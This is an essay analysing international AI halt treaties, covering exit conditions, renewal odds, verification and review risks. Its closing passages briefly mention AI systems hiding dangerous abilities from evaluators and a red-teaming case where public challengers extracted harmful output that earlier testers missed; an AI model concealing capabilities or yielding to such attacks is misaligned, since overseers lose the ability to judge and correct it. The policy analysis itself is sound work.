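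Critics and defenders of MIRI's agreement disagree less than they first appear to about how the halt would end. The critics say the agreement has no exit plan. A defender replied that its governing body could approve further development once somebody made a convincing case that it was safe, and that a more detailed plan would imply knowledge nobody has today. The critics answered that a halt with this provision would amount to the plan they themselves propose. They seem largely right, and much of the dispute is therefore about what to allow in the first decade.

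### The case for an open-ended ban

The strongest reason for a ban without a deadline is that AI's safety problems may take longer to solve than any convenient deadline would allow. Barnett and Scher write that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems with confidence. Aguirre argues that many dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, which would make that too early to end a ban. A few companies or governments could use obedient superhuman AI to take control of most of the economy, and others could use it to invent new weapons.

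Some supporters of a long halt want to use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves. One of them thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. One *AI 2040* author replied that a large increase in the whole population's intelligence would be very unlikely even in 60 years. At the four-treaty rate, an agreement has a 26 percent chance of lasting that long. Enhancing a small group of researchers might take less time, but the author worried that some of them would use their abilities to race toward superintelligence.

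Governments might be unable to maintain a permanent ban even if one is necessary. The need for it might make them try harder, as fear of nuclear war did. But a 90 percent chance of lasting a century requires a lapse rate of about 0.1 percent a year, and need alone cannot bring the rate that low. Barnett and Scher recognize this problem and ask which features would let a halt survive changes of government. They say it would have to be stronger than the Iran deal. They also warn that giving governments central control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarian rule, which a longer halt would prolong.

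### Can shorter agreements add up to a long one?

No single treaty has to last the whole period if governments keep renewing or replacing it. Barnett and Scher think a short pause would give governments time to prepare the institutions for a longer one. But a short pause could also make a longer pause harder to achieve if chips and knowledge spread in the meantime.

An agreement that must be renewed is less likely to last. Governments would have to renew a five-year agreement three times for it to last 20 years. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, all three succeed 73 percent of the time. Adding a withdrawal risk of 1.5 percent a year reduces the chance of lasting 20 years to 54 percent, compared with 74 percent for an agreement of unlimited duration with the same withdrawal risk. Governments might still prefer short terms, because they could sign sooner and use each renewal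 to tighten a limit that had become too loose.

An AI agreement would be easier to renew if a majority of its parties could extend it for everyone, as the NPT allowed. But a majority could not force the United States or China to stay in. For those two countries, renewal would be closer to that of New START, which the United States and Russia extended once, shortly before it was due to expire, and never agreed to replace.

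### Would an agreement be too weak to help?

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that China favors international controls on AI because it intends to cheat. The institute says American companies would mostly obey because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. It compares this with German behavior under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behavior during the Cold War.

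The comparison is a better argument for demanding verification than for refusing to negotiate. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, which had them. An AI agreement that relied on each country's courts to enforce it would indeed be a bad deal for the United States.

An online essay from May 2026 went further and argued that international law cannot prevent extinction from AI. It cited North Korea, which joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons anyway, and Russia, which invaded Ukraine after promising in 1994 to respect its borders. Its more original argument was that a government may expect to win the race to superintelligence, whereas Soviet and American leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, and that the government will act on this belief even if it is wrong. The essay concluded that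 a flawed treaty would be worse than none, since it would stop the most careful companies and leave secret authoritarian programs running.

One reply was that 21 years passed between North Korea's joining the NPT and its first nuclear test. That is a fair point about delay, but much of the credit probably belongs to a separate 1994 deal that froze its plutonium program. Another reply was that treaties are like ordinary laws, which people often break without making the legal system worthless. Others thought governments might behave differently once they believed superintelligence could kill everyone, including themselves.

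According to an estimate in the same reply that mentioned North Korea, a flawed treaty would gain at least a decade, because China would need that long to catch up if American developers stopped. This looks too hopeful. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need about six months if only the United States paused. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A weak agreement might therefore gain very little time, and its value would depend on how people used that time.

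A less hopeful reply was that nuclear weapons are expensive to maintain, whereas human-level AI would at first be enormously profitable. This may be the best argument that an AI agreement would be harder to keep than SALT was. But an agreement would make things worse only if it slowed careful developers much more than careless ones, and a treaty that tracked nearly all large chip clusters would be less likely to do that than a promise without inspections.

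### What if the danger cannot be ended either?

Permanent limits will probably fail, but a strategy doesn't have to aim at ending the danger, because that might be impossible too. Defensive technology might never catch up, and Scher and colleagues expect at least some AI-enabled weapons to be far cheaper to use than to defend against. Alignment might have no solution that people can check. If so, an agreement that limits the danger for 30 years is still worth having, because the only alternative is to face it sooner.

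Some proposed endings also depend on permanent arrangements. In the version of *AI 2040* that Astral Codex Ten describes, governments eventually hand control of their nuclear missiles and other vital powers to AI systems they have come to trust. Treaties could then fail without causing disaster, but only if the AI enforcers never failed. The plan would replace a risk that people understand fairly well with one that nobody has yet been able to test.

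An exit condition may never be met, even after the danger has passed. Finke notes that a condition that closely tracks the real danger will usually be hard to verify, which leaves room for endless dispute. If the limits end only when a global AI project includes a particular country, that country can prolong them by staying out. If they end after a period without serious accidents, somebody who wants them to continue can cause an accident.

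Relaxing the limits too early is the more dangerous mistake. Companies that stand to profit would put great effort into passing any test, whether or not their systems were safe. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. None of them got harmful output in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened a public challenge, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty body that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limits too early.

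Frequent reviews make it more likely that one of them will wrongly declare superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues would hold a review conference every three years, or ten in 30 years. If each had a 5 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance of at least one such error would be 40 percent, nearly as high as the chance of a lapse over the same period at the four-treaty rate. Finke would raise the training limit in small steps, which could reveal a problem before it became serious. That works only if dangerous abilities appear gradually and the first systems with those abilities do not hide them.
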